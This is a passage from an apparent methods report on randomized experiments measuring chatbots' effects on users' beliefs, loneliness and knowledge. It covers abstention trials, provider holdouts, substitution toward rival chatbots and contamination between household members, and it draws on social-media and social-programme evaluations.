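Shi and colleagues later used the same trial to study whether people would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. People could choose both. Over the 28 days, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. The rise in choosing AI depended on what people had talked about.

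| Assigned topic | Chose AI at the start | Chose AI after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

This is a change in attitude, and the researchers assigned the topics at random. However, the topic was an instruction to the user, not a feature of the model. The result suggests that a new version could change people's preferences if it drew them into more personal conversations, but it doesn't show that any version does so.

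The personal and non-personal groups also differed by 11 points at the start. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand comparisons. The gap may still be due to chance, or it may have arisen because the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preference for AI, which helps correct for this gap but not for other differences that may have accompanied it.

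Kirk and colleagues came closest to measuring how a model version affects a belief. After four weeks, people who had used the warm versions were 4.9 points more likely than those who had used the cold ones to believe that AI systems are actually conscious, though most people in the trial still didn't believe it. In a separate experiment, 1,506 people had only one conversation each, and the difference was 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that changing this belief takes repeated conversations.

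That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, and a single conversation may still have a small effect. The warm versions also displayed emotions and claimed to have lived experiences, which is close to direct testimony about the question. A chatbot's emphasis in answers about a road charge would probably have a weaker effect. The warmest and coldest versions also differed more than two successive releases of a commercial chatbot are likely to.

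The warm versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional health (0.00 SD, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04 SD, from −0.02 to 0.10), and people did not find them more helpful. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, but it did make the AI seem slightly more like a friend and more conscious.

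Google DeepMind's trial also produced mostly null results for personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant differences between the three groups in how close people felt to the chatbot, how competent or useful they thought it was, or how much they regretted sharing information. Personalisation also didn't make people accept more impossible suggestions from the AI. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of about 0.3 SD, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.14 SD shift that Shu and colleagues found among readers of GPT-4o's historical summaries.

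Feelings of closeness and ratings of competence and usefulness instead rose from session to session in all three groups. After the five days, people were also more willing to say it is acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things. Repeated use seems to have mattered more than personalisation, but everyone in the trial had five sessions, so the amount of use was not randomized. People may have become more comfortable with the chatbot, or with answering the same questions about it. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have needed another group that answered the questions without using the chatbot.

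## Withholding AI from a comparison group

A provider can withhold the chatbot from a comparison group in several ways. These differ in who goes without it, which determines the effect measured.

| Method | Who is compared with whom | Effect it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed access | New users admitted now, and new users told to wait | Starting to use the chatbot, among people who sought it out |
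| Feature holdout | Users with a feature, and users without it | What the feature adds to the rest of the product |
| Paid abstention | Users paid to stop for a long time, and users who carry on or stop briefly | Stopping, among users who accept the payment |
| Encouragement | Non-users offered, say, a free trial, and non-users offered nothing | Starting, among people whom the offer persuades |
| Staggered rollout | Regions or accounts that already have the product, and those still waiting | Having access, until the last group gets it |

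Delayed access is the simplest way to withhold a chatbot. When someone in the road-charge city registers, the provider could toss a coin to decide whether to open her account at once or in eight weeks, and survey everyone just before the eight weeks end. Everyone eventually gets the chatbot, which makes it easier to justify withholding a useful product. But the comparison lasts only as long as the wait, and someone who wanted a chatbot enough to register may use a rival one while waiting. New users may also differ from the hundreds of millions of people who already use chatbots.

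A staggered rollout applies the same idea to a whole launch, using a lottery to decide who gets the product first. The evidence is weaker without a lottery. For example, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied the American launch of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, by comparing traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the corresponding articles in other languages. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) points out that anything else that affected English-language traffic in those months could distort the comparison.

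Agarwal and Sen ran a feature holdout instead. In early 2026, 1,065 American users of the Chrome browser installed an extension for two weeks. Each person had a 36 percent chance of seeing Google as usual and a 36 percent chance of getting a version of the extension that hid the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Google produced a summary for about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, people clicked on ordinary results 0.61 times per search without the summary and 0.38 times with it, a drop of 38 percent. (The trade news site PPC Land reports that a June revision of the paper puts the drop at 39.8 percent.)

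Participants generally didn't work out what the extension was changing, and those without the summaries were just as satisfied with their searches. Holding back a single feature has the advantage of being easier to hide than holding back a whole chatbot, which anyone would notice. People who click less may also see fewer sources, which could affect their beliefs, but the study mainly measured clicks and satisfaction.

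Increasing people's AI use can be as difficult as reducing it. For the remaining participants, the extension sent all searches to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Many dropped out, and others installed different extensions to get around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat this group's results as exploratory.

Researchers can encourage people to use a chatbot without forcing anyone to use or avoid it. For example, the provider could offer a free month of its paid version to a random half of the non-users on a mailing list. Suppose 30 percent of people who get the offer start using the chatbot, compared with 10 percent of those who don't. If the offer itself doesn't affect anyone's opinion of the road charge, any average difference between the halves comes from the 20 percent whose behaviour it changed. The average effect on these people is called the complier effect. It doesn't measure the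 effect on people who would have signed up anyway or on those who turned the offer down.

### Stopping is not the reverse of starting

Because so many people already use chatbots, the most practical way to create a comparison group is often to pay some users to stop using them. But if a chatbot has changed someone's beliefs, taking it away may not change them back.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of asymmetry on the social network X. For about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users to keep to either X's algorithmic feed or a feed with the newest posts first, assigned at random. Before the experiment, about 76 percent of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the newest-first feed, so the researchers could study the switch in both directions. In all, 4,965 people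 completed the final survey.

Switching people from the newest-first feed to the algorithmic one moved an overall index of their political opinions 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For instance, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the newest-first one changed the index by only 0.02 SD, which was not distinguishable from zero, even though this group was three times as large.

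The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after switching it off. If that is right, the null result of the 2020 newest-first experiment on Facebook and Instagram is harder to interpret, because that experiment only switched the algorithm off and could have missed a change that had happened years earlier.

However, the people on X had chosen their original feeds. Those on the newest-first feed were slightly older, more likely to have been to college and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but people who change a default setting may also differ in ways that a survey doesn't record.

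A chatbot's influence can persist after people stop using it, because they may remember its arguments. Suppose that two years of conversations have raised someone's support for a road charge by five points, and that half of this shift would fade in the six months after she stopped. Two weeks without the chatbot would then lower her support by about a quarter of a point. A two-week abstention experiment would probably detect no effect, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the chatbot had never influenced her.

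Taking a chatbot away from users can have effects that introducing it did not. Suppose a user cancelled her local newspaper once she could ask the chatbot about city politics. If she loses access to the chatbot, she has neither source until she subscribes again, and she may know less than she did before she first used it.

A provider could study the effects of both starting and stopping in similar people by randomizing twice. It could first delay access for a random group of new users, then six months later offer money to a random group of those with access to stop using the chatbot. The study would take most of a year. It would measure the effect of starting in everyone given access and the effect of stopping only in those who stayed and accepted the money, but these groups would have more in common than new users and people with years of experience.

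### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an abstention experiment led from Stanford University. The researchers recruited American ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants had to use ChatGPT as their main AI assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, and use Chrome as their main browser. They also had to be willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers screened 7,900 people, of whom 2,895 would accept that payment, 1,250 met all the requirements and 625 took part.

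Between May and July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 306 people to abstain from AI for 14 days and 319 for one day. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which covers all their devices, so the researchers could detect ChatGPT use on phones. They relied on participants' own reports for other assistants on phones.

The control group gave up AI for one day so that its experience would resemble that of the group that gave it up for 14. If the controls had carried on as usual, only the 14-day group would have been asked to live without AI. Its members might have reported feeling better because they guessed that the researchers expected it (a demand effect), or been the only ones to quit in annoyance. With a one-day control, both groups install the extension, give up AI for a time and answer the same surveys. The study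 then compares 14 days without AI to one day instead of none, which probably makes little difference. Participants still know how long they have gone without AI, so the design can reduce demand effects but not eliminate them.

Participants completed short daily questionnaires and answered longer surveys before the abstention, four times during the two weeks, and again two weeks later. Loneliness fell by 0.099 SD in the group that abstained for 14 days, relative to the control group (p = 0.028). These participants also reported more social support (0.104 SD) and more frequent in-person contact (0.183 SD). Abstaining had no significant effect on their emotional state, broader well-being or time spent working.

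At the follow-up, loneliness was 0.164 SD lower in the 14-day group than in the control group (p = 0.016). Both groups were free to use AI again by then, and people in the 14-day group said they were using it less. However, ChatGPT usage data shared by 326 people showed no significant difference between the groups, so it is unclear whether the later effect comes from the original two weeks or from lighter use afterwards.

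The loneliness result is fairly fragile. Its p-value implies a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01 SD, and the researchers had chosen the sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD. They had registered a plan to compare the groups at the end, adjusting for starting levels, but their main analysis instead used all the surveys together, which gives more precision. An analysis closer to the plan gave estimates of similar size in the same direction.

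Among those who completed the final survey, 81.4 percent of the 14-day group and 91.6 percent of the one-day control group had fully complied. However, 85.9 percent of the 14-day group completed that survey, compared with 74.3 percent of the control group. Having the control group abstain for one day was supposed to help prevent such a gap, which can bias the results if different kinds of people leave each group. The difference in pay may explain the gap, because people earned an $80 bonus for two weeks of abstention and $5.71 for one day.

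Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but daily time spent on it made no detectable difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more of their lives. If so, two weeks of abstention would affect recent adopters less. But people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

The experiment measured social outcomes but not participants' political views or factual beliefs. It also excluded everyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, probably including many of the people who depend on it most. If a chatbot shapes those people's beliefs more than others', a version of the experiment with questions about politics would still underestimate the average effect.

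Another difficulty in applying this design to beliefs is that participants may turn to other people in place of the AI. About 8 percent of those in the 14-day group who described how their social lives had changed said they had asked other people things they would otherwise have asked an AI. Someone who would have asked ChatGPT about the road charge might ask her brother instead. Any change in her opinion would then reflect both the loss of the chatbot and her brother's view of the charge.

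### Leaving Facebook and Instagram before an election

The social media experiment that Zhao and colleagues took as a model did measure political beliefs. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta, which placed invitations in the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users. The final samples had 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram, all of whom used the platform for more than 15 minutes a day. Fewer than one in 500 of the invited Facebook users ended up in the sample.

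The researchers offered a random 27 percent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the US presidential election. The others received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison covers the remaining five. Meta deactivated the accounts, but people could log back in if they gave up the payment. On a typical day, 15 to 20 percent of the six-week group still used the platform, compared with about 90 percent before the experiment. Final survey completion rates differed between the two groups by about two percentage points on each platform, far less than in the AI experiment.

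The table shows 95 percent intervals for the effects on five political outcomes. These are complier effects, meaning effects on people who stayed off the platform because of the larger payment.

| Outcome | Facebook (SD) | Instagram (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Political knowledge | −0.07 to 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| Dislike of the other party relative to one's own | −0.06 to 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.00 |
| Distance between the parties on policy issues | within ±0.04 | within ±0.04 |
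| Belief that the election was legitimate | within ±0.04 | within ±0.04 |
| Favourability toward Donald Trump | −0.03 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.02 |

None of these effects was significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Staying off the platforms did reduce political participation, by 0.17 SD for Facebook and 0.09 SD for Instagram, mainly because people posted about politics and signed petitions online less often. It did not detectably change whether they voted.

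The small overall effect of Facebook on knowledge combines two opposite tendencies. People who left Facebook were about 0.10 SD worse at telling real news events from invented ones. For example, they were less likely to know that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. But they may have been slightly better at recognising misinformation (0.04 SD, not significant after correction), and fewer of them believed that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. News knowledge also fell in other studies, including a Facebook deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election (*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*).

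The most disputable result is that leaving Facebook may have reduced Trump's support by the equivalent of 1.3 percent of his voters switching to Joe Biden. This estimate just missed the researchers' threshold for significance. Allcott and colleagues also caution that Trump's favourability fell so little that one would expect less than a third of that change in votes.

Even the precise null results may not hold at other times. An earlier Facebook deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, reduced polarization on policy issues by 0.10 SD, more than twice the largest effect compatible with the 2020 results. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because political news was so pervasive in 2020 that people encountered it with or without Facebook, or because the two studies asked about different issues. Similarly, a chatbot may have little influence on people's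 views of the road charge in the last week of a loud campaign but more a year earlier.

These experiments also remove individual people from a platform that everyone else still uses. If a whole city lost its chatbots, local newspapers might change what they printed and officials might explain the charge differently. Paying a few thousand scattered users to abstain can't reveal such effects.

### The closest AI experiments on beliefs

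Studies that pay ordinary users to give up AI and then measure their political beliefs are hard to find, if any exist. Researchers have instead compared AI with no AI within a single session. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) asked people about their political attitudes before and after they either argued about politics with a chatbot, for a median of 16 minutes, or completed a writing task without AI. Neither this writing task nor the placebo conditions in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* changed people's use of chatbots at home.

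In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomized access to AI and measured its effect on what people knew. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. In each of eight time slots, they allowed AI in one computer room and forbade it in another. About 70 percent of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, compared with almost none of the others.

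All the students then took a test without AI. Those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD), and a week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD). The gains faded among those who had used AI to write for them, though these students had chosen to use it that way. Contractor and Reyes therefore provide some evidence that AI access can affect knowledge for at least a week after the access ends.

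The students' test had correct answers, which they were trying to learn. Opinions about a road charge are different, because learning more about the charge from a chatbot could make people like it more or less.

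## When the comparison group uses other AI tools

Suppose OpenAI withholds ChatGPT from a random group of users in the road-charge city for two months. One of them asks Gemini, Google's chatbot, what the charge would cost her. Another types the question into a search engine and reads the AI-written summary above the results. A third asks a colleague, who looks it up with Claude. None of this breaks the experiment's rules, and OpenAI has no control over Google's or Anthropic's services, so many people in its comparison group still use AI, though not ChatGPT.

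Switching takes little effort for people who already use several chatbots. In February 2026, about half of American adults said they used AI chatbots (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). In the same survey, 44 percent of adults said they used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 17 percent Microsoft's Copilot, 14 percent Meta AI, 8 percent Grok, 6 percent Claude and 3 percent Character.ai (Pew Research Center, *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026). These shares add up to 116 percent of adults, so the average chatbot user uses more than two of them.

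The market-data firm Apptopia (2026) gives a lower figure, about 20 percent of AI users using at least two apps. The figures probably differ because Apptopia counts apps, while Pew asked whether people ever use a chatbot, on any device. Even people with only one chatbot usually have a search engine too. eMarketer's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* (2026) reports a 95 percent overlap between ChatGPT's users and Google's, and Google often puts an AI summary above its results.

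These figures describe people who can use any tool they like, and people who lose access to one may behave differently. In a July brief, Apptopia (2026) compared the time people spent in one chatbot app during the 30 days before and after they downloaded another. In all but one of the cases it examined, people spent more time in the first app after downloading the second. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT. People who can choose freely therefore seem to add tools more often than they replace them. People locked out of ChatGPT have a much stronger reason to use another chatbot, but these data don't show how many would.

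### From assignment to exposure

A simpler problem is that some people in the holdout group may keep using ChatGPT, while some people with access never open it. Suppose 80 percent of people with access use ChatGPT, and 10 percent of the holdout group use it through a second account. Random assignment gives both arms the same mix of people, and we can sort them by whether they would use ChatGPT in each arm.

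| What the person would do | Share of people | Contribution to the intention-to-treat effect |
|---|---|---|
| Use ChatGPT only if she has access (complier) | 70% | 0.70 × the average effect on compliers |
| Use it in either arm | 10% | 0 |
| Use it in neither arm | 20% | 0 |
| Use it only if held out | 0%, by assumption | 0 |

People who would do the same thing in either arm contribute nothing, because their assignment doesn't change what they use. The whole difference between the arms comes from the 70 percent who comply, and this share equals the difference in exposure, 80 percent minus 10 percent. Dividing by it gives the effect on them:

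complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share exposed with access − share exposed when held out)

If support for the road charge is 0.035 SD higher in the arm with access, the complier effect is 0.035 ÷ 0.70, or 0.05 SD. Economists call the complier effect the local average treatment effect, a term from a 1994 paper by Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist.

The formula assumes that the provider assigns people at random, that assignment affects beliefs only by changing exposure to the chatbot, and that being held out doesn't increase anyone's exposure. The second assumption would fail if the holdout notice made people suspicious of technology companies and that suspicion changed their view of the cameras that enforce the charge. The third would fail if a user who had ignored ChatGPT borrowed her brother's account out of curiosity after losing access. The formula would then subtract the effect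 on her beliefs instead of adding it.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the result leaves out people who would find a way to use ChatGPT whatever the provider did, and ChatGPT may influence these people the most.

### A rough complier effect for giving up AI

Zhao and colleagues' two-week abstention experiment shows how the estimated effect can depend on the definition of exposure. Loneliness fell by 0.099 SD relative to a one-day control group. Of the 263 people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 214 (81 percent) had abstained fully. If nobody in the control group abstained for the whole two weeks, the complier effect is 0.099 ÷ 0.81, or about 0.12 SD. The 95 percent interval widens in proportion, to roughly −0.23 to −0.01 SD.

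This calculation is rough, partly because Zhao and colleagues classed anyone who sent ChatGPT even one message during the abstention period as non-compliant. Someone who used it once, on the ninth day, therefore counts the same as someone who went back to daily use. She still went almost two weeks without AI and probably felt most of the effect, but the formula assumes she felt none and attributes her share of it to the compliers.

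Heckman, Smith and Taber (1998), in *Accounting for Dropouts in Evaluations of Social Programs*, examined the same problem among people who leave a programme after receiving part of it. They concluded that partial treatment typically violates the assumption the formula needs. If the 19 percent who broke the rules cut their AI use by half as much as the others, and the effect is proportional to the cut, the divisor should be 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5, or about 0.9, which makes the estimate 0.11 SD.

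Correcting for other errors would raise the estimate. The 81 percent compliance rate excludes 43 people in the two-week group who did not complete the final survey. If all of them had gone back to AI, the full compliance rate would be 214 out of 306, or 70 percent, and an effect of 0.099 SD across the whole group would imply a complier effect of 0.14 SD. Any unreported use of other assistants on phones would lower real compliance further.

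### Close substitutes

Dividing the estimated effect by the difference in ChatGPT use between the groups corrects for people in the comparison group who keep using ChatGPT, but not for those who switch to Gemini, because they have complied with their assignment not to use ChatGPT. The result is still the effect of having ChatGPT compared with whatever people use in its place.

Economists had this problem when they evaluated American job training. Between 1987 and 1989, the National JTPA Study randomly assigned 20,601 people to be offered or refused services under the federal Job Training Partnership Act. *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments* (Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues, 2000) documents that many people who were refused found good substitutes, while many who were accepted dropped out. Among young women whom staff had recommended for classroom training, 58.6 percent of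 those offered the programme received such training in the following 18 months, but so did 40.1 percent of those refused it (Heckman and Smith, 2000, *The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates*).

The share of people who had been trained therefore differed by only 18.5 percentage points between the experiment's two groups. The experiment found negligible effects on young women's earnings and negative effects on young men's, and Congress cut the youth budget from $540 million in 1994 to $110 million in 1995. Even if training works, a programme may add little to what is available elsewhere. Heckman and Smith conclude that the classroom training raised earnings compared with no training, though probably not by enough to justify its cost.

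One way to estimate the effect of training compared with none is to divide the gain by the difference between the groups in the share of people who received training from any source. For young men in the classroom group, the unadjusted gain was $334 in the year after training. Heckman and Smith found that dividing by the difference in the share trained raised it to $1,883, while dividing by the difference in hours of training raised it to $693. The $1,883 estimate has a standard error of $2,877, so it is compatible with a large gain, no gain or a large loss.

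The calculation also assumes either that training has the same effect on everyone or that people don't use what they know about their own likely gain when they decide whether to train. Heckman and Smith call this a very strong assumption. A chatbot provider could similarly divide the difference in beliefs between its two groups by the difference in their use of any AI. It would then have to assume that Gemini changes beliefs just as ChatGPT does, and that people who switch are no easier to influence than people who give up AI altogether.

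Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, worked out what an experiment measures when people can use close substitutes for the programme being tested. They studied Head Start, the American government's preschool programme for poor children. In 2002 a lottery offered places to some of more than 4,000 applicants and refused the rest. The early gains in test scores were small and soon faded, and many scholars and policymakers concluded that Head Start didn't work.

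However, many of the children without an offer went to other preschools. The offer reduced the share of children in other preschools from 31.5 to 8.3 percent and the share cared for at home from 55 to 9.5 percent. Of the children who attended Head Start because of the offer, 34 percent would otherwise have gone to another preschool. The complier effect is a weighted average over these two groups of children, and the same equation applies to a chatbot:

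complier effect = S × (effect of this chatbot against a rival) + (1 − S) × (effect of this chatbot against no AI)

S is the share of compliers who would use a rival if they lost this chatbot. In the Head Start study, 0.34 of compliers would otherwise have attended another preschool, so S was 0.34. The complier effect after the first year was about 0.25 SD. Kline and Walters estimate that Head Start raised scores by about 0.35 SD compared with home care, and by an amount indistinguishable from zero compared with other preschools. Compliers who would otherwise have been in home care therefore account for 0.66 × 0.35, or about 0.23 SD, of the 0.25 SD effect.

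The lottery shows the weighted average and S, but it can't separate the two effects, because nobody knows which children in Head Start would otherwise have gone to another preschool. To separate them, Kline and Walters had to model how families choose and how those choices relate to test scores. Feller and colleagues used different assumptions and only a vocabulary test, and estimated a gain of 0.21 SD over home care. Both teams found that most of the benefit went to children who would otherwise have stayed at home, but their estimates of its size differ considerably.

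The alternatives available to the comparison group can also change over time. Kline and Walters suggest that older studies found larger benefits from Head Start partly because they compared it with home care, whereas by 2002 many more poor children had access to another preschool. Something similar may be happening with chatbots. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026), citing the data firm Sensor Tower, reports that ChatGPT's share of chatbot users worldwide fell below half for the first time in March 2026. By the end of May it was 46.4 percent, against 27.7 percent for Gemini and 10.3 percent for Claude. If ChatGPT becomes easier to replace each year, repeating the same holdout would give smaller estimates even if ChatGPT influenced its users as much as before.

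### What a rival's slant does to the estimate

Suppose ChatGPT raises support for the road charge by 0.05 SD compared with using no AI. Everyone with access uses it and nobody in the holdout group does, but 60 percent of the holdout group switch to one rival and the rest use no AI. If the rival has the same slant, those who switch end up with the same beliefs they would have had with ChatGPT. The experiment then measures an average effect of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.02 SD. It misses 60 percent of ChatGPT's effect compared with no AI, even though all users complied with their assignment.

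Other rivals would distort the estimate differently.

| Rival's effect compared with no AI (SD) | ChatGPT's effect compared with the rival (SD) | Effect the experiment measures (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

If the comparison group uses a rival with the opposite slant, ChatGPT looks more influential than it is. A rival with a stronger slant in the same direction can make ChatGPT appear to reduce support for the charge when it actually increases it. For beliefs, the direction of this bias depends on the content of the other tools' answers, though researchers often call it substitution bias and expect it to shrink effects.

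Chatbots from different companies may have similar slants. Hewitt and colleagues compared six companies' models and found no significant overall difference, though the groups were small. If the big chatbots do influence people in much the same way, a holdout by one provider will usually understate the effect of using a chatbot compared with using none.

### Measuring what people use instead

The provider needs at least an estimate of S. It can ask volunteers in both arms to install a browser extension that records visits to AI sites, share their phones' records of time spent in each app, or answer a survey. The extension misses phone use, and app records don't show whether someone asked about the road charge or something else. Neither detects when a participant hears an answer from a colleague who looked it up in Claude. The survey can cover this, if participants know where the colleague's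 answer came from.

Estimates of chatbot use depend heavily on the survey question. When Pew asked adults whether they ever use Claude, 6 percent said yes. Epoch AI (2026), working with Ipsos, asked about the past week in three waves in March and April, and its estimates ranged from 3.0 to 4.4 percent. For a holdout, the useful measure is how much more the held-out group uses rival chatbots than the group with access does. Someone who would ask Gemini a question every day in either group isn't substituting it for ChatGPT, although ChatGPT may influence her less because she already uses Gemini.

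Dropping the people who switched would make the two arms incomparable, but the provider might try to separate the two effects by comparing groups that switch at different rates. In Pew's survey, 34 percent of people aged 30 to 49 used Gemini, compared with 11 percent of those aged 65 and over. If a ChatGPT holdout had a smaller effect on the younger group, that could be because more of them switched to Gemini or because younger people are harder to persuade. Kline and Walters tried the equivalent with Head Start, and their data were inconsistent with the assumption that the groups differed only in how many children had an alternative.

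### Limiting or changing the substitutes

Blocking many AI services at once brings the comparison group closer to using no AI. Zhao and colleagues' extension blocked web addresses and every page under them. This works for a site that is only a chatbot, but it can't remove an AI summary from a search page without blocking the search engine too. Agarwal and Sen's extension hid only the summaries, so researchers could combine the two methods. Both methods require participants who agree to install software, and these people may differ from a provider's ordinary users.

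Providers could also coordinate their holdouts. If OpenAI and Google used the same function to hash users' email addresses with a shared experiment name, they could withhold their chatbots from the same people without exchanging customer lists. People who use a different address for each service could be assigned to different arms.

If the two companies used different experiment names, their assignments would be independent, producing four groups. Suppose that both chatbots have the same slant, that using both has no more effect than using one, and that everyone uses ChatGPT if she can. Among people without ChatGPT, 60 percent use Gemini if it is available, and nobody turns to another tool. Support for the charge, relative to people with neither chatbot, would then look like this:

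| | Gemini available | Gemini withheld |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT available | 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD |
| ChatGPT withheld | 0.03 SD | 0 |

The effect of ChatGPT is 0.02 SD when both groups can use Gemini (left column) and 0.05 SD when neither can (right column). Real users in the group with neither chatbot could still turn to Claude or Grok, so each additional provider that joined would improve the comparison. Public examples of such a joint holdout are hard to find, if any exist. Each company would have to turn away its own customers, some of whom might never come back, and let a competitor see its results.

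A single provider could randomize what its held-out users do instead, for example by offering a random half of them a free month of a rival's paid version. If the offer raises the share using the rival from 60 to 80 percent and the rival's effect is 0.05 SD, average support will differ between the halves by 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.01 SD. Dividing that difference by 0.20 recovers the rival's effect on the people whom the offer persuaded. The provider could also pay some held-out users to avoid all AI, which would lower the share using rivals. Either method requires a very large sample, because so few people change what they use.

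If none of this is possible, the provider can report a range instead of a single number. Suppose the holdout experiment finds an effect of 0.02 SD, and the provider estimates from surveys that 60 percent of the holdout group switched to a rival chatbot. Rearranging Kline and Walters's equation gives the effect compared with no AI as (0.02 − 0.6 × the effect compared with the rival) ÷ 0.4. If the provider assumes that the two chatbots' effects differ by at most 0.02 SD, the effect compared with no AI is between 0.02 and 0.08 SD. If it assumes equal effects but thinks that between 50 and 70 percent switched, the range is 0.04 to 0.07 SD. These ranges don't include ordinary statistical uncertainty. A separate experiment randomly assigning people to the two chatbots could narrow the first range, and better records of rival use could narrow the second.

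### When substitution belongs in the answer

Kline and Walters argue that substitution is "not a design flaw" of an evaluation. A government deciding whether to offer more Head Start places needs to know how much children would gain compared with where they would otherwise be, which for some is another preschool. An experiment that artificially closed the other preschools would not measure that gain.

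The same applies to OpenAI if it wants to know how much ChatGPT adds to people's support for the road charge while Gemini remains available. That effect is 0.02 SD, and blocking Gemini would make the estimate worse. A regulator considering whether to suspend ChatGPT alone could use the same figure. The estimate has to come from people who switch to other tools about as often as ordinary users would, so a holdout among a provider's own customers is preferable to a study of volunteers. The holdout also has to last long enough for people to find a replacement, as they would after a permanent suspension.

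In a test of two versions of ChatGPT, switching to a rival can be part of the effect. If version B irritates people and they start asking Gemini instead, some of the difference in beliefs between the arms will come from Gemini's answers. OpenAI would want to include that part when deciding whether to launch version B, because the same switching would happen after the launch, but not when trying to find out whether version B's answers are slanted.

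The substitution-inclusive effect is the wrong measure of how chatbots as a whole affect public opinion. Suppose five companies' chatbots each raise support for the charge by 0.05 SD compared with no AI, and everyone who loses access to one switches to another. Each company would find an effect of zero in a large, careful holdout and could truthfully report that its product makes no difference to what people think about the charge, even though support would be 0.05 SD lower if none of the five existed.

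## Contamination between groups

Suppose a married couple in the road-charge city both use ChatGPT, and OpenAI has assigned her to version A and him to version B. She reads about faster buses, he reads about the cost to low-paid commuters, and they talk about the charge over dinner. His opinion of the charge now depends partly on which version she was assigned.

Experiments usually assume no interference, meaning that each person's outcome depends only on their own assignment. If a wife's version of the chatbot also affects her husband, he has four potential outcomes instead of two, one for each combination of their versions. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, relies on the no-interference assumption in a mathematical analysis of chatbot A/B tests. She notes that it can fail if users learn from one another, or if a model's answers to one person depend on its earlier conversations with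 others.

A provider deciding whether to launch version A wants to compare what people would believe if everyone had A with what they would believe if everyone had B. An A/B test observes neither situation, because both versions are in use at once. Contamination can therefore make the measured effect smaller or larger than the effect of a full launch, or give it the wrong sign.

### Shared accounts and talk at home

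Shared accounts and devices shrink the measured effect. Suppose version A raises support for the road charge by two points relative to B, and each person gets a fifth of their answers through somebody else's account, which is equally likely to be in either arm. People assigned to A then get 90 percent of their answers from A, while people assigned to B get 10 percent from A. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the measured effect is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 points. The provider could reduce the problem by excluding accounts that already seemed to have several users before the experiment began.

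Conversation is harder to detect, but experiments on voting give some idea of how much people in the same household influence each other. In Nickerson's *Is Voting Contagious?* (2008), canvassers visited households with two registered voters and gave whoever answered the door either an appeal to vote or a pitch about recycling. About 60 percent of the appeal's effect passed to the other voter. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues put the figure at about 30 percent for text messages sent to young Danes (*How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels within Households and Families*).

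The largest of these experiments is less conclusive. *Examining Voting Spillover Effects of Text Message Reminders* (Lindgren, Nyman and Oskarsson, 2025) compared 250,000 Swedes who were texted before the 2019 European election with nearly three million who were not. The message raised turnout among recipients by 0.3 percentage points. For each household member who received it, other people's turnout rose by an estimated 0.15 points, but the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.34, so this effect could be zero. The researchers found no effect on colleagues and could rule out one as small as 0.1 points.

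Among people who were unlikely to vote, having a household member who got the reminder lowered turnout by 0.45 points. Lindgren and colleagues had not expected this, and speculate that the reminder led some committed voters to vote early and alone, leaving their partners with nobody to go with.

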